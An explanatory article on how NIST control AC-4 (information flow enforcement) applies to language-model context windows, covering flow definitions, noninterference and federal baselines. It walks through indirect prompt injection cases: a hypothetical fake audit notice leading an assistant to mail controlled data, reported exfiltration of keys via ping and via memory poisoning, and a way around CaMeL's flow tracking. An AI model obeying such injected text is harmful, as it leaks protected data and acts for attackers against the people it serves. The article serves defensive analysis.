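# How NIST AC-4, information flow enforcement, applies to language-model context windows

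## What AC-4 requires and what a context window holds

AC-4, "Information Flow Enforcement", is a security control in Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalog of safeguards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AC-4 requires a system to move information only along routes that the responsible organization has approved.

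The examples in AC-4 come from networks, file transfers and gateways. Agencies and their contractors now also run assistants built on large language models. Such an assistant processes its operator's instructions, a user's question, retrieved documents and the results of software tools as one continuous sequence, the context window. AC-4 does not mention context windows, so anyone who applies the control to one must first work out what its terms refer to there.

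### The control and its blank

The catalog groups its controls into 20 families, including access control, or "AC". The controls are mandatory for federal information systems, including those that contractors operate for agencies (NIST, 2020). National security systems have separate rules, although officials may select the same controls for them, and the Department of Defense has its own guidance. Whether a system must implement AC-4 depends on the baselines, which are standard selections of controls that NIST publishes in a companion volume.

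Each entry in the catalog has a control statement that prescribes a capability, followed by a discussion, related controls, enhancements and references. The discussion offers explanations and examples that organizations may use as needed, so it does not have the force of the control statement. This difference matters for AC-4 because its control statement is a single sentence, and most of the material that helps interpret it is in the discussion.

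AC-4 requires a system to "enforce approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information within the system and between ..." based on "organization-defined information flow control policies". It does not specify a technology or define a flow. Because the requirement covers flows within the system, an agency that controls only what crosses the outer edge of its network has addressed only part of it.

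The phrase about policies, which is in square brackets in the original, is an organization-defined parameter, a blank that the agency fills in. AC-4's blank is an "assignment", which leaves the wording entirely to the agency, unlike a "selection", which offers a printed list of options. The agency's wording becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the system against the completed statement, so two agencies can both satisfy AC-4 while enforcing quite different rules. NIST also lets an organization use one control several times with different values, so an agency could write one flow policy for its network and another for an AI assistant. If it writes only the network policy, assessors can judge the assistant only against that policy.

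### Where information may travel

In its discussion of AC-4, NIST says that flow control regulates where information can travel, "in contrast to who is allowed to access the information". For example, a supply clerk may be allowed to open a stock list, but AC-4 governs whether the list can then be sent to a contractor's server or over the open internet.

NIST illustrates this with examples from network administration. Administrators block outside traffic disguised as internal traffic, keep export-controlled information from crossing the internet unencrypted, and refuse web requests that do not come from the organization's own proxy server. They also limit transfers between organizations according to the structure and content of the data. Each case has an identifiable sender and receiver, and a device between them that can inspect what passes.

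Such devices are mostly firewalls, gateways and guards (a guard inspects each message between two networks and passes only what its rules permit). They control flow based on the information's characteristics, its path, or both. For example, a packet filter uses the addresses in a header and a message filter uses the message content. NIST also mentions stricter arrangements. A system can let users view information held elsewhere without transferring any of it, or check write permissions before it accepts anything from outside. Hardware can restrict traffic to one direction. An organization can also install trustworthy mechanisms for regrading, which means changing the security label on a piece of information.

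NIST gives particular attention to transfers between security domains. A security domain is an environment under one security policy and one authority, and a transfer between two domains may break the policy of either. NIST expects the information's owners to give guidance for such transfers at designated policy enforcement points, where a mechanism allows or blocks them.

An agency that needs more than the base control can add control enhancements, which are numbered additions that make a control stronger, more specific or more functional. An enhancement applies only if the agency selects it, and it cannot be used without the base control. The numbers do not rank the enhancements. AC-4's enhancements are numbered 1 to 32, but NIST has withdrawn 16 and 18, leaving 30.

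NIST states that enhancements 3 through 32 "primarily address cross-domain solution needs". Cross-domain solutions, such as high-assurance guards, are products that connect separate security domains, and NIST adds that such capabilities are generally not available in commercial off-the-shelf products. Fifteen of the 30 enhancements open with the condition "when transferring information between different security domains". If an outside email and an internal file sit in the same language-model context, it is unclear whether anything has passed between domains, and so whether those fifteen apply. "Primarily" does not rule out other uses, and an agency can still select an enhancement for a system that is not a cross-domain product.

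The text of AC-4 has been stable. NIST issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog on August 27, 2025, with changes mostly about software patches and updates, and the list of changes does not include AC-4. NIST's web page *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), last updated in July 2026, shows no later release. The same control may also appear as "AC-04" because NIST added leading zeros to its identifiers in a 2023 patch.

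### How an application fills the context

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines a large language model as a function that takes in one sequence of tokens and returns another. Tokens are integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the input sequence for one run of the model is its context. Strictly, the "context window" is the limit on how many tokens fit, but people also use the term for the text itself, which is the sense that matters for AC-4.

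*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) points out that calls to a model are independent. Each call's context must therefore repeat whatever the model needs from the user's previous requests, its own replies, and its tool calls and their results. An ordinary program around the model adds this information to the context. Developers call this program the agent, the harness or the application.

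Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the prompt is assembled for Codex, an OpenAI coding agent. Codex sends a structured list to OpenAI's server, which arranges it into a prompt. The system message comes first, then the definitions of the available tools, then instructions that ship with the agent or come from a configuration file. The conversation items follow, starting with a description of the restricted environment in which shell commands run, then any standing instructions from the developer or the user, the current working directory, and finally the user's request. Each item has one of four roles, which in descending order of priority are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". Before the model runs, software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens.

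An office assistant also needs documents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes the usual way to retrieve them. A retriever converts the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches an index for passages with similar numbers, and appends the text of the best matches to the context. A passage's sensitivity and authorship don't affect whether it is selected unless the developers add a check for them.

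The model's output is also text. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) states that a model "cannot act; it can only produce text". Some of that text is an answer for the user, and some of it is a tool call, a structured passage that contains the name of a tool and the values to use with it. The surrounding system, which holds the passwords and keys, reads the call and executes it. The application then appends the tool's result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user without a further call. Sending a message or changing a record therefore requires ordinary program code to run, and a developer can place a check there to enforce a flow rule.

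The context grows as the work goes on. In Codex, Bolin writes, each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged, which saves computation. A paragraph that enters at the second step is therefore still present at the twentieth. When the context becomes too long, the application replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Early versions of Codex used a summary written by the model. The current version uses a list that includes an encrypted item the application cannot read. Both versions condense material from different sources together, so a program that needs to track where each part came from must record this before compaction.

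### Indirect prompt injection

The roles in a prompt are closer to a recommendation than to a boundary between trusted and untrusted text. According to Bolin, a role indicates how much weight the content should have. The model runs the tokens of a system message and a stranger's email through the same computation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes the input as a single stream with no separation by source.

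Older software had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers responded with prepared statements, which keep the command separate from the user's data. Language models lack a reliable equivalent. Developers have tried marking where the data begins and ends, but persistent attackers have consistently found ways around the marks, and the researchers conjecture that attackers will get around any separation that relies on the model itself. Though unproven, the conjecture is a good reason not to base a mandatory control on the model's own ability to tell commands from data.

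Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, attributes it to the lack of separation between trusted internal instructions and untrusted external data. In direct prompt injection, a user types malicious text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the model will later retrieve, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if an authorized person had given them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also calls the attack "agent hijacking", lists the theft of a user's sensitive data among the likely results. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or access to the model, only a way to put text in content the model will read.

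Attacks on real products show how little an attacker needs to extract data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a hidden prompt in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and send them out. Many commands that could contact unknown servers needed a person's approval, but the developers had exempted "ping", a small utility that tests whether a server responds. The agent used ping to send the keys out inside a request for a server's address. In another case, an attacker planted instructions in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT app for Mac through text in an untrusted document or website. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker in the web address of an invisible image.

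The researchers compared eleven such attacks with five established security principles, including least privilege and the complete checking of requests. Secure information flow was the only principle that failed in all eleven. The researchers picked the cases as representative, so the count doesn't measure how often flows fail in general, but it does suggest that a control on information flow targets the right problem.

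### An assistant in a logistics office

For example, a military logistics office might run an assistant for its supply officers. The office handles controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that law or government policy requires it to protect. The assistant reads CUI files, web pages and mail from outside the office, and it has two tools, "send mail" and "update record". For one request, its context holds the following parts.

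| Part of the context | In this office | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The office's instructions | The office's administrators |
| Tool descriptions | "Send mail" and "update record" | The application's developers |
| User request | The officer's request | The officer |
| Retrieved file | A CUI supply file with stock levels and delivery dates | Office staff |
| Retrieved message | An email from an outside sender | Anyone who has the address |
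| Retrieved page | A web page with a shipping schedule | Whoever runs the site |
| History | Earlier model output and tool results | The model and the tools, on the basis of everything above |

Now suppose that the outside sender is hostile, or that someone has taken over the account of an honest supplier.

1. The officer requests a comparison of the delivery dates in the supplier's email with those in the supply file, and a correction of the record where they differ.
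2. The application retrieves the file, the email and the web page and places their text in the context, after the office's instructions and the officer's request.
3. Below the delivery dates, the email contains a paragraph in the style of an audit notice. It directs the reader to send the complete stock table to an outside address before changing any record.
4. The model produces a call to "send mail", with that address as the recipient and the stock table, copied from the CUI file, as the body.
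5. The application executes the call with its own credentials, and the office's mail server delivers the message.
6. The application appends the tool's confirmation to the context. The model then produces a call to "update record" and, after that, a short answer which tells the officer that the dates are now correct.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test very close to this. The injected text posed as a mandatory compliance audit, and the agent's only protection was a prompt against data theft. The agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. The researchers compared this with a rule outside the model that blocks outgoing mail once both untrusted input and sensitive data have entered the agent's context.

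Ordinary access control would have blocked nothing in the logistics office. The officer may read the supply file, the assistant may send mail, and strangers may write to the office. The harm came from where the stock table was sent and whose instructions caused it to be sent there, which is much closer to what AC-4 covers.

It is less obvious which of these steps are flows that AC-4 governs. The control is usually applied by a filter on the mail server, which could stop the message at step 5 if it could recognize a stock table in the body. But information had already moved several times by then. The CUI file had entered the context from a records system, the emailed audit notice had entered it from outside the office, and part of the file had gone from the context into the tool call. The notice also determined who would receive that part of the file, although the outgoing message did not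 need to contain any of the notice's text. If the notice had instead contained a request to put a false delivery date in the record, no protected data would have left the office.

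## What counts as an information flow inside one context

AC-4 restricts the flow of information but does not define "flow". In the logistics office, the definition determines whether the control applies as soon as the supply file and the audit notice enter the same context, or only when the assistant's mail goes out. An agency could defend at least three readings, one based on the boundaries that information crosses, one on how the application assembles the context, and one on what influences the model's output.

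### Three readings of the word

Under the boundary reading, a flow is a transfer across a network or service interface. The office's incoming mail, the assistant's outgoing messages and its requests to the records system are all flows. The context is the working memory of one process, so what the model does with text there is computation rather than a flow. This is a natural way to treat software, since few people would apply AC-4 to a figure that moves between two spreadsheet cells. It is also easy to implement, because firewalls and mail gateways are already in place at these interfaces.

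Its weakness is that it does not track where information came from. When the assistant calls "update record", the transfer runs from the assistant to the records system, and the office has approved both. That description doesn't show that the new delivery date came from a stranger's email.

The assembly reading counts those transfers as flows, along with every insertion of text into the context. Ordinary program code performs each insertion, so a developer can attach a rule to it, for example that a CUI file and an outside email may never share a context. The boundary reading does not support such a rule, because the office may legitimately fetch the file and receive the email. But a rule on insertion can only admit or refuse a passage. Once both texts are in the context, the rule cannot distinguish an answer that draws on the file from one that draws on the email.

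Under the influence reading, information flows from a source whenever an output or action depends on that source. The audit notice flows into the outgoing mail because the assistant would not have sent the mail without it. This is the widest reading, and it is close to what computer security researchers have meant by "information flow" since the 1970s.

### Explicit and implicit flows

The research usage of "information flow" goes back to Dorothy Denning's paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning assigns each piece of information a security class and orders the classes by where information may flow. For instance, public information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a public file. The order is a lattice, so any two classes have a lowest class into which information from both may flow, and information that combines the two takes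 that class. A program is secure if no sequence of its operations produces a flow that the order forbids.

Denning distinguishes explicit from implicit flows. An explicit flow occurs when an operation transfers a value directly, such as when a program copies `a` into `b`. An implicit flow occurs when a value determines whether an operation runs. Suppose `b` starts at 0 and the program sets it to 1 only if `a` is negative. Anyone who reads `b` afterwards learns whether `a` was negative, although the program never copied any part of `a`. Even when the assignment does not run, `b` is still 0, which shows that `a` was not negative.

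The same ordering can protect secrecy or trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026), which applies flow control to agents that work across many requests, traces these two uses to two classic models. In the Bell-LaPadula model, sensitive data should not reach a destination that isn't authorized to receive it. In the Biba model, untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs. The leaked stock table violates the Bell-LaPadula rule, and a false delivery date in the record would violate the Biba rule. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes the goal for agents in Biba's terms, as keeping untrusted data from exerting unauthorized influence over privileged tool calls, memory updates or other state changes.

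*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies Denning's distinction between explicit and implicit flows to language models. It calls a flow explicit if fragments of the source appear in the result, even in altered form, and implicit if the source controls the decision to produce the result but its content does not appear there. A reviewer can find the "if" that creates an implicit flow in an ordinary program, but not in a language model, because the branching takes place in the weights.

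### Noninterference and its probabilistic form

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the idea of influence precisely and called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. Similarly, if no change to a program's protected input changes what an observer sees when everything else is held fixed, then no information flows from that input to that observer, explicitly or implicitly. The property concerns pairs of runs, so a log of one run cannot establish it.

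A language model complicates the comparison because it usually samples its output. Two runs with the same context can produce different messages, so a difference between two messages proves nothing. The probabilities have to match instead:

P(a | x, s) = P(a | x, s′) for every a, x, s and s′

Here s and s′ are two versions of the protected input, such as two supply files with different stock levels. Everything else in the context is x, and a is anything the observer might see, such as a mail with a certain recipient and text. The formula requires that the choice of file not change the probability of any observation. For integrity, s and s′ are two versions of the outside email, and a is a protected action, such as a change to a record. An assessor can estimate both sides of the formula by running the assistant many times with each version, but can't test every possible pair.

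Real systems also stop some runs, for instance when a monitor refuses a tool call. Whether a run stops can itself depend on the secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, therefore use a weaker property, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. Let μ(a) be the probability that a run finishes with observation a under one version of the input, and ν(a) the same probability under the other. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run never finishes. The property requires that some third set of probabilities ω exists such that:

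μ(a) ≤ ω(a) and ν(a) ≤ ω(a) for every a, and the sum of all ω(a) is at most 1

The property holds if the two versions would look the same to the observer had the unfinished runs finished in some suitable way. Suppose the assistant sends a standard acknowledgement with probability 0.6 under one file and 0.5 under the other, and otherwise stops. The property holds because ω can assign the acknowledgement a probability of 0.6, which covers both cases. If the assistant instead answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one file and "no" with probability 0.9 under the other, the property fails, because ω would have to add up to at least 1.8 and probabilities cannot total more than 1.

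The weaker property is the same as the exact equality above if every run finishes. Garby and colleagues prove that when some runs don't finish, the leak, measured as the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities, is at most the average chance of not finishing. A system that rarely blocks a run therefore leaks little through its refusals in any one run.

### The argument for the influence reading

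The case for using the influence reading in AC-4 has three steps:

1. AC-4 covers flows within the system as well as those between systems.
2. Any token that a model produces can depend on any earlier token in its context.
3. A tool call can therefore carry information from every source in the context, and this is a flow that AC-4 covers.

The phrase "within the system" may not cover flows inside a context window. NIST describes flows between "designated sources and destinations", which suggests servers, processes and files that someone can name. AC-4(2), the enhancement on processing domains, likewise concerns flows between separate processing spaces. A context window lies inside one such space, and no one has designated a paragraph in it as a source. These points are the best textual support for the boundary reading.

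However, the influence reading does not need sources or destinations inside the model. The office can designate the supply file, the supplier's mailbox and the outside address as sources and destinations, then ask whether information passes from one to another through the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly places enforcement at the agent's "action boundary", the interfaces through which the agent reads files, runs commands, sends data or changes stored state. If the system blocks a prohibited action there before it runs, no violation has occurred.

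The claim about dependence has strong support. In the usual kind of language model, the internal state at each position is a function of all the tokens up to that position, so the state that determines the next token depends on the whole context (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves the stronger result that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from those states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to next-token probabilities. If that extension holds, changing one stock level in the supply file would change those probabilities at least slightly, and exact noninterference would fail for anyone who could see them.

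An outsider usually sees much less, perhaps one message or one tool call. A particular call can be equally likely whichever of two files is in the context, even when the full probabilities differ. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds numbers. They therefore don't show that every action depends on every source, though they do remove any general reason to assume that an action is independent of a source in the same context.

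The strongest practical objection is that such dependence is too common to be useful. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) argues that noninterference is too strong a target for agents. If any token may weakly affect any later token, a cautious system marks nearly everything as sensitive or untrusted and blocks useful work. The paper instead measures influence in bits, by making small changes to the numerical representation of a passage and calculating an upper bound on how much an observer of the output could learn about the change. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the model complies. The method attributes 82 bits of influence to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the rest.

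An agency could then require permission only for flows above a certain size. The method missed very few of the injections and leaks in the benchmarks, so this is a reasonable way to find suspicious influence. But a threshold is better understood as a choice about which flows to permit than as a definition of flow, for two reasons. First, the guarantee covers only small changes around one prompt, and an attacker can rewrite the whole email. Second, the harm from a leak doesn't depend on its size in bits, since one bit can reveal whether a unit has received its ammunition.

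The final step, from dependence to flow, is the most open to dispute. NIST describes AC-4 as regulating where information can "travel", and its examples all involve data that arrives somewhere. The audit notice influenced the mail, but it is not obvious that this counts as travel. However, NIST sometimes uses the term "information flow" where nothing is copied. Its discussion of SC-4, the control on shared system resources, mentions covert channels, in which someone manipulates a shared resource "to violate information flow restrictions". For example, one program could vary how long a task takes so that another can read a secret from the delays. NIST also lists SC-31, the control on covert channel analysis, as related to AC-4, but one could argue that NIST gave covert channels their own control because AC-4 does not cover them.

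NIST also applies AC-4 to "control plane traffic", such as the routing messages that determine where other data goes. A false routing message can divert a document without containing any of its text, as the audit notice diverted the stock table. But NIST treats the routing message itself as the traffic to control, so the comparison supports rules on what may enter a context more directly than it supports the influence reading.

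AC-4's wording permits the influence reading but does not require it. The case for that reading is stronger for secrecy than for integrity. A recipient who can infer a file's contents has received information from it in the ordinary sense, whereas the complaint about integrity is that information had an effect it should not have had. An agency that wants AC-4 to cover such effects should say so in its flow policy.

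### Guarantees from outside the model

Garby and colleagues show that the influence reading can be enforced without understanding the model's internal workings. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its secrecy and trustworthiness. A conversation with the model also carries a label, which is at least as restrictive as the label of anything the program has sent to it. Each reply takes on the conversation's label, and if the program runs the reply as code, the code runs under that label too.

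LLMbda assumes that every reply depends on everything in its context. To keep untrusted text from affecting later steps, a program can process it in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation. Tools check labels before they act. Garby and colleagues proved that every program in the language satisfies termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, including programs that run code the model has written. The proof, which they checked in the proof-checking system Lean, does not assume that the model behaves well.

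CaMeL shows how easily flow tracking can miss an implicit flow. Its main model writes a program that a separate interpreter runs. CaMeL labels data by source and blocks an email that the program would send only if an account balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a way around this. In a simplified version, the program sets a variable called "rich" to true and changes it to false only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks "rich" as dependent on the balance. The program can then send an email because "rich" is true, which tells the recipient that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover. An attacker who can see whether each attempt fails can learn one bit per attempt and eventually the whole secret.

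The other system, FIDES, labels the model's context according to everything in it. Garby and colleagues point out that its secrecy guarantee, "explicit secrecy", protects a secret against explicit flows but deliberately ignores implicit ones, which pass through data-dependent control. They consider this guarantee weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are in a context window. An agency that adopts the influence reading should therefore ask which property a product guarantees, since "taint tracking" (following marked data through a program) may cover only explicit flows.

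Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Using GPT-5.2 and with no attack, it completed 36 of 48 task runs. CaMeL completed 32 with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. The comparison covers one set of 16 tasks, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that strict tracking need not halve the number of tasks an agent completes.

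Part of that usefulness comes from endorsement, where the program explicitly raises a value's trust label. Endorsement weakens the guarantee for integrity, though not for secrecy. The guarantee also depends on developers labeling the sources correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

### Four hard cases

The readings differ most clearly when information leaves the supply file in a less obvious form than a copied table, or when an email affects an action without supplying any of the action's content.

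| Case | Boundary reading | Assembly reading | Influence reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant mails a line from the supply file word for word | A flow when the mail leaves | A flow when the file enters the context and when the mail leaves | A flow from the file to the recipient |
| The assistant mails a paraphrase of that line | A flow when the mail leaves, but with no copied text to detect | The same as for the exact copy | The same as for the exact copy |
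| The assistant answers "yes" to a question about stock levels | A flow from the assistant, with no visible link to the file | A flow into the context, and a one-word flow out | A flow of at most one bit from the file |
| An outside email changes which tool the assistant calls | The email's arrival and the tool call are separate flows | The email's entry into the context is also a flow | A flow from the email to the choice of tool |

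The verbatim quotation is a flow under every interpretation, and an ordinary mail filter has a fair chance of stopping it. The paraphrase is harder to detect. In a test case described by Cai and colleagues, a web page contained instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in polished language. The memo gave the patient's diagnosis and treatment without repeating any phrase from the note, so a filter that searches for copied text would miss it. A rule against any report that follows a web search would catch the memo, but it would also block harmless reports.

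*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more selective method. Code outside the model keeps a list of the sensitive records the agent has read. When the agent tries to send a message to an unknown recipient, a checker compares it with all of those records. The checker can then look for paraphrases, selective omissions and coded references, which a filter that sees only the outgoing text would probably miss.

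The yes/no answer shows why the amount of text is a poor guide to information flow. Suppose the supplier asks whether the office holds more than 500 generators. The answer carries at most one bit, but ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, identify one number among 1,024. FIDES has an option that lets yes/no values past a policy check because each has limited influence. Its developers left the option off in their own evaluation. Letting a single answer through is defensible only if there is a cap on how many answers the same person can obtain.

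Not replying can reveal the same information. If the assistant acknowledges an email only when stock is low, a sender who gets no reply learns that stock is not low. The assistant has transferred nothing, so under the boundary reading there is no flow.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the change of tool with an agent that normally passed its search results to a program for running code. An attacker planted a search result saying that all results must first go to a certain web address, and the agent sent them there. To detect this, Cai and colleagues replace the planted text with neutral content and check whether the agent would still have made the call, which approximates noninterference in practice. They present this as a case where the source leaves no trace in the call, but the attacker's web address appears in both the planted result and the call. In the logistics office, the recipient's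 address likewise came from the audit notice. A rule that forbids outside text in the "recipient" field would stop both attacks without testing for influence. A purely implicit case would be an email that causes the assistant to send the stock table to a contractor already in the office's address book.

On 400 test scenarios, Cai and colleagues' method scored 0.928 on F1, a combined measure of missed flows and false alarms, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Cai and colleagues wrote the scenarios around the kinds of flow their method targets, which probably favors it. The method examines logs after the agent has acted. AC-4 requires a system to enforce its flow rules, so this kind of audit can support the control but cannot satisfy it alone.

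### Injected instructions as a flow or an access failure

An injected instruction can look like a failure of access control, because an attacker with no authority to use the office's mail tool got the assistant to use it for him. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy", Norm Hardy's 1988 term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into misusing it. On this view, the remedy is to check on whose behalf the assistant is acting.

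That check needs information that access control does not have. The assistant made the call with its own credentials during the officer's session, and every identity the mail server could examine was valid. To discover that the attacker was behind the call, the system would have to know which text caused the model to produce it. The failure may be one of access, but detecting it requires tracking how that text influenced the call, which is an information flow.

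The catalog gives more support to the access view. NIST names the Biba model as an example under AC-3(3), the enhancement on mandatory access control. It covers injection attacks under SI-10, and lists AC-3 and AC-6, but not AC-4, as related to the enhancement on preventing them. An agency could reasonably document its defenses against prompt injection under SI-10, AC-3 and AC-6.

AC-4 would still apply to the leak of the stock table. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that security requirements apply whether a prohibited action results from an attack, a model error or a misaligned objective. If the assistant had mailed the table to the supplier by mistake rather than because of an injected instruction, the same CUI would have reached the same kind of recipient. A flow rule that stops the injected leak would also stop the accidental one.

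Neither approach can stop every injected instruction. Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had authorized the file to determine the payment, so the flow was legitimate. A flow rule could stop the attack only by refusing the task, as the agent did without endorsement.

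### AC-4 and its neighboring controls

Several other controls in the catalog could stop part of the attack on the logistics office. The table compares what each would catch if the audit notice contained a request for the stock table, and if it contained a request to enter a false delivery date in the record.

| Control | What it checks | Stock table sent to the attacker | False date in the record |
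|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Whether a user or process may use a file or tool | Misses it, because every access had approval | Misses it for the same reason |
| AC-6, least privilege | Whether a process has more access than its tasks require | Catches it if the assistant has no mail tool for this task | Misses it, because the task requires the update tool |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Communications at external and key internal interfaces | Catches it if the gateway recognizes the table or refuses the address | Misses it unless the office also inspects calls to the records system |
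| SI-10, input validation | Whether inputs have a valid form and valid values | Misses it, because free text has no fixed form | Misses it if the date is plausible |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Whether information may go from this source to this destination | Catches it if the policy bars CUI from outside mail | Catches it only if the policy limits what outside mail may change |

AC-3 and AC-4 overlap more than the table shows. Base AC-3 governs access, but AC-3(3) also restricts what users and processes may do with information after they obtain it, including passing it to anyone who lacks authorization. NIST considers AC-3(3) most applicable where a mandate governs access to CUI or classified information and some users are not authorized to see all of it. An office that has selected AC-3(3) may already have a rule that forbids the leak, but it would still have to enforce that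 rule on a process that mixes CUI with everything else it reads.

AC-6 is the simplest protection in this example. The officer asked for a comparison and a correction, and neither requires sending mail. But many offices will give an assistant the same tools for all its work, and an officer who asks it to reply to the supplier needs it to have the mail tool. Once the assistant has that tool, AC-6 permits it to send mail and does not restrict what the mail contains.

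SC-7 overlaps with AC-4 more than any of the others, and under the boundary reading the two are nearly the same. A gateway can block unknown addresses or search for stock tables, but it inspects only the finished message, so it cannot directly detect that a one-word reply depends on a CUI file.

SI-10 comes closest to describing the cause of the attack. NIST warns that software may interpret an attacker's data as control information, and in SI-10(6), the enhancement on injection, it recommends interfaces that separate data from code. Language models have no reliable interface of this kind, but the office can still use SI-10 to check that a delivery date is a real date within a sensible range.

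A plausible false date is difficult for AC-4 as well. The officer asked the assistant to correct the record using the supplier's email, so the email was supposed to influence the date. A flow policy can limit that influence to the date field of this supplier's record, or require the officer to confirm the change, but it cannot determine whether the date is true.

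## The flow policy an organization has to define

AC-4 leaves the agency to choose among the three readings of "flow", and the agency makes that choice when it fills in the organization-defined parameter. The logistics office could validly write any of these sentences there:

- The mail server sends the assistant's messages only to addresses on an approved list.
- The application never places a CUI file and text from outside the office in the same context.
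- The application treats every message that the assistant writes while a CUI file is in its context as CUI.

The first sentence follows the boundary reading, and the mail server can enforce it on its own. The second follows the assembly reading and applies to the code that builds the prompt. The third follows the influence reading, because even a one-word reply counts as CUI. An agency that refers to its existing network security policy has also chosen a reading, perhaps without noticing, since the people who wrote that policy were probably thinking about firewalls.

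### Which baselines select AC-4

Agencies rate the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three ratings normally determines a system's control baseline. SP 800-53B, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), includes AC-4 in the moderate and high baselines but not in the low one. An agency with a low-impact assistant therefore does not have to define a flow policy unless it adds AC-4 itself.

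National security systems use Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) Instruction 1253 (2022), which lists each control separately under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Cloud services that agencies use go through FedRAMP, a federal authorization program. FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* page sorts controls into lettered classes. For AC-4, Classes C and D match NIST's moderate and high baselines.

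| Control | NIST | CNSS | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4, base control | Moderate and high | Moderate and high, for confidentiality and integrity | Classes C and D |
| AC-4(3), dynamic flow control | None | None | None |
| AC-4(4), encrypted information | High | High, for confidentiality and integrity | Class D |
| AC-4(21), separation of flows | None | None | Classes C and D |

AC-4(4) keeps encrypted information from bypassing flow controls. NIST counts any encoded data that a filter does not recognize as encrypted. If the office had a high-impact system, it would therefore have to address the possibility of an assistant writing the stock table in an encoding the mail filter can't read.

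The AC-4 enhancements on labels, processing domains, policy filters and human review are in neither NIST's nor CNSS's baselines. To deal with insiders and advanced attackers, CNSS adds many controls to NIST's selection, but none are AC-4 enhancements. An agency that wants these enhancements for its assistant has to select them itself.

The case for the influence reading is weaker on whether AC-4 covers integrity, but CNSS's table does select the control for integrity as well as confidentiality. NIST's list of controls that support only confidentiality includes SC-4, on shared system resources, but not AC-4. This doesn't show that either body had injected instructions in mind, but it does mean that an agency can write rules about untrustworthy text into its flow policy without stretching the control's purpose.

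None of the three bodies, including CNSS and FedRAMP, assigns a value to AC-4's parameter. CNSS sets values for many other controls, such as a 72-hour limit for disabling expired accounts, but it leaves a parameter open when no single value would suit every national security system.

### Whether firewall rules are enough

The office could write its existing firewall rules into the blank and have a good argument that it satisfies AC-4. The control requires enforcement of "organization-defined" policies, and the office would have defined one. NIST's examples of enforcement include devices that filter packets by their headers. The phrase "within the system" isn't much of an obstacle, because the office can point to firewalls between its internal networks. If the firewalls work as configured, assessors have grounds to find the control satisfied.

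The weak point is the office's decision to use firewall rules as its flow policy. NIST treats assigning parameter values as part of tailoring, the process of fitting a baseline to a particular system. It expects tailoring decisions to be defensible, with a sound rationale and an explicit judgment about risk. The office therefore has to explain why firewall rules are adequate for a system that contains this assistant.

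NIST lists several conditions that its baselines do not address, and says that a system that meets any of them probably needs additional controls. One is that law or policy requires special protection for the information, which is true of controlled unclassified information (CUI) by definition. Another is the presence of advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay with a target over time), which a military office should assume. A third is communication across security domains, which may well include the office's email with outside suppliers.

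The authorizing official, who decides whether a system's risk is acceptable, can reject the firewall-only policy on these grounds. For national security systems, CNSS requires that official or a designee to approve the security plan, including every tailoring decision. It also says an agency should remove a control only because of a judgment about risk, not because it cannot implement the control. That information is hard to trace through a language model is therefore not a sufficient reason to drop AC-4. An agency that cannot implement AC-4 and has no substitute must document and justify the gap and add it to its plan for correcting weaknesses.

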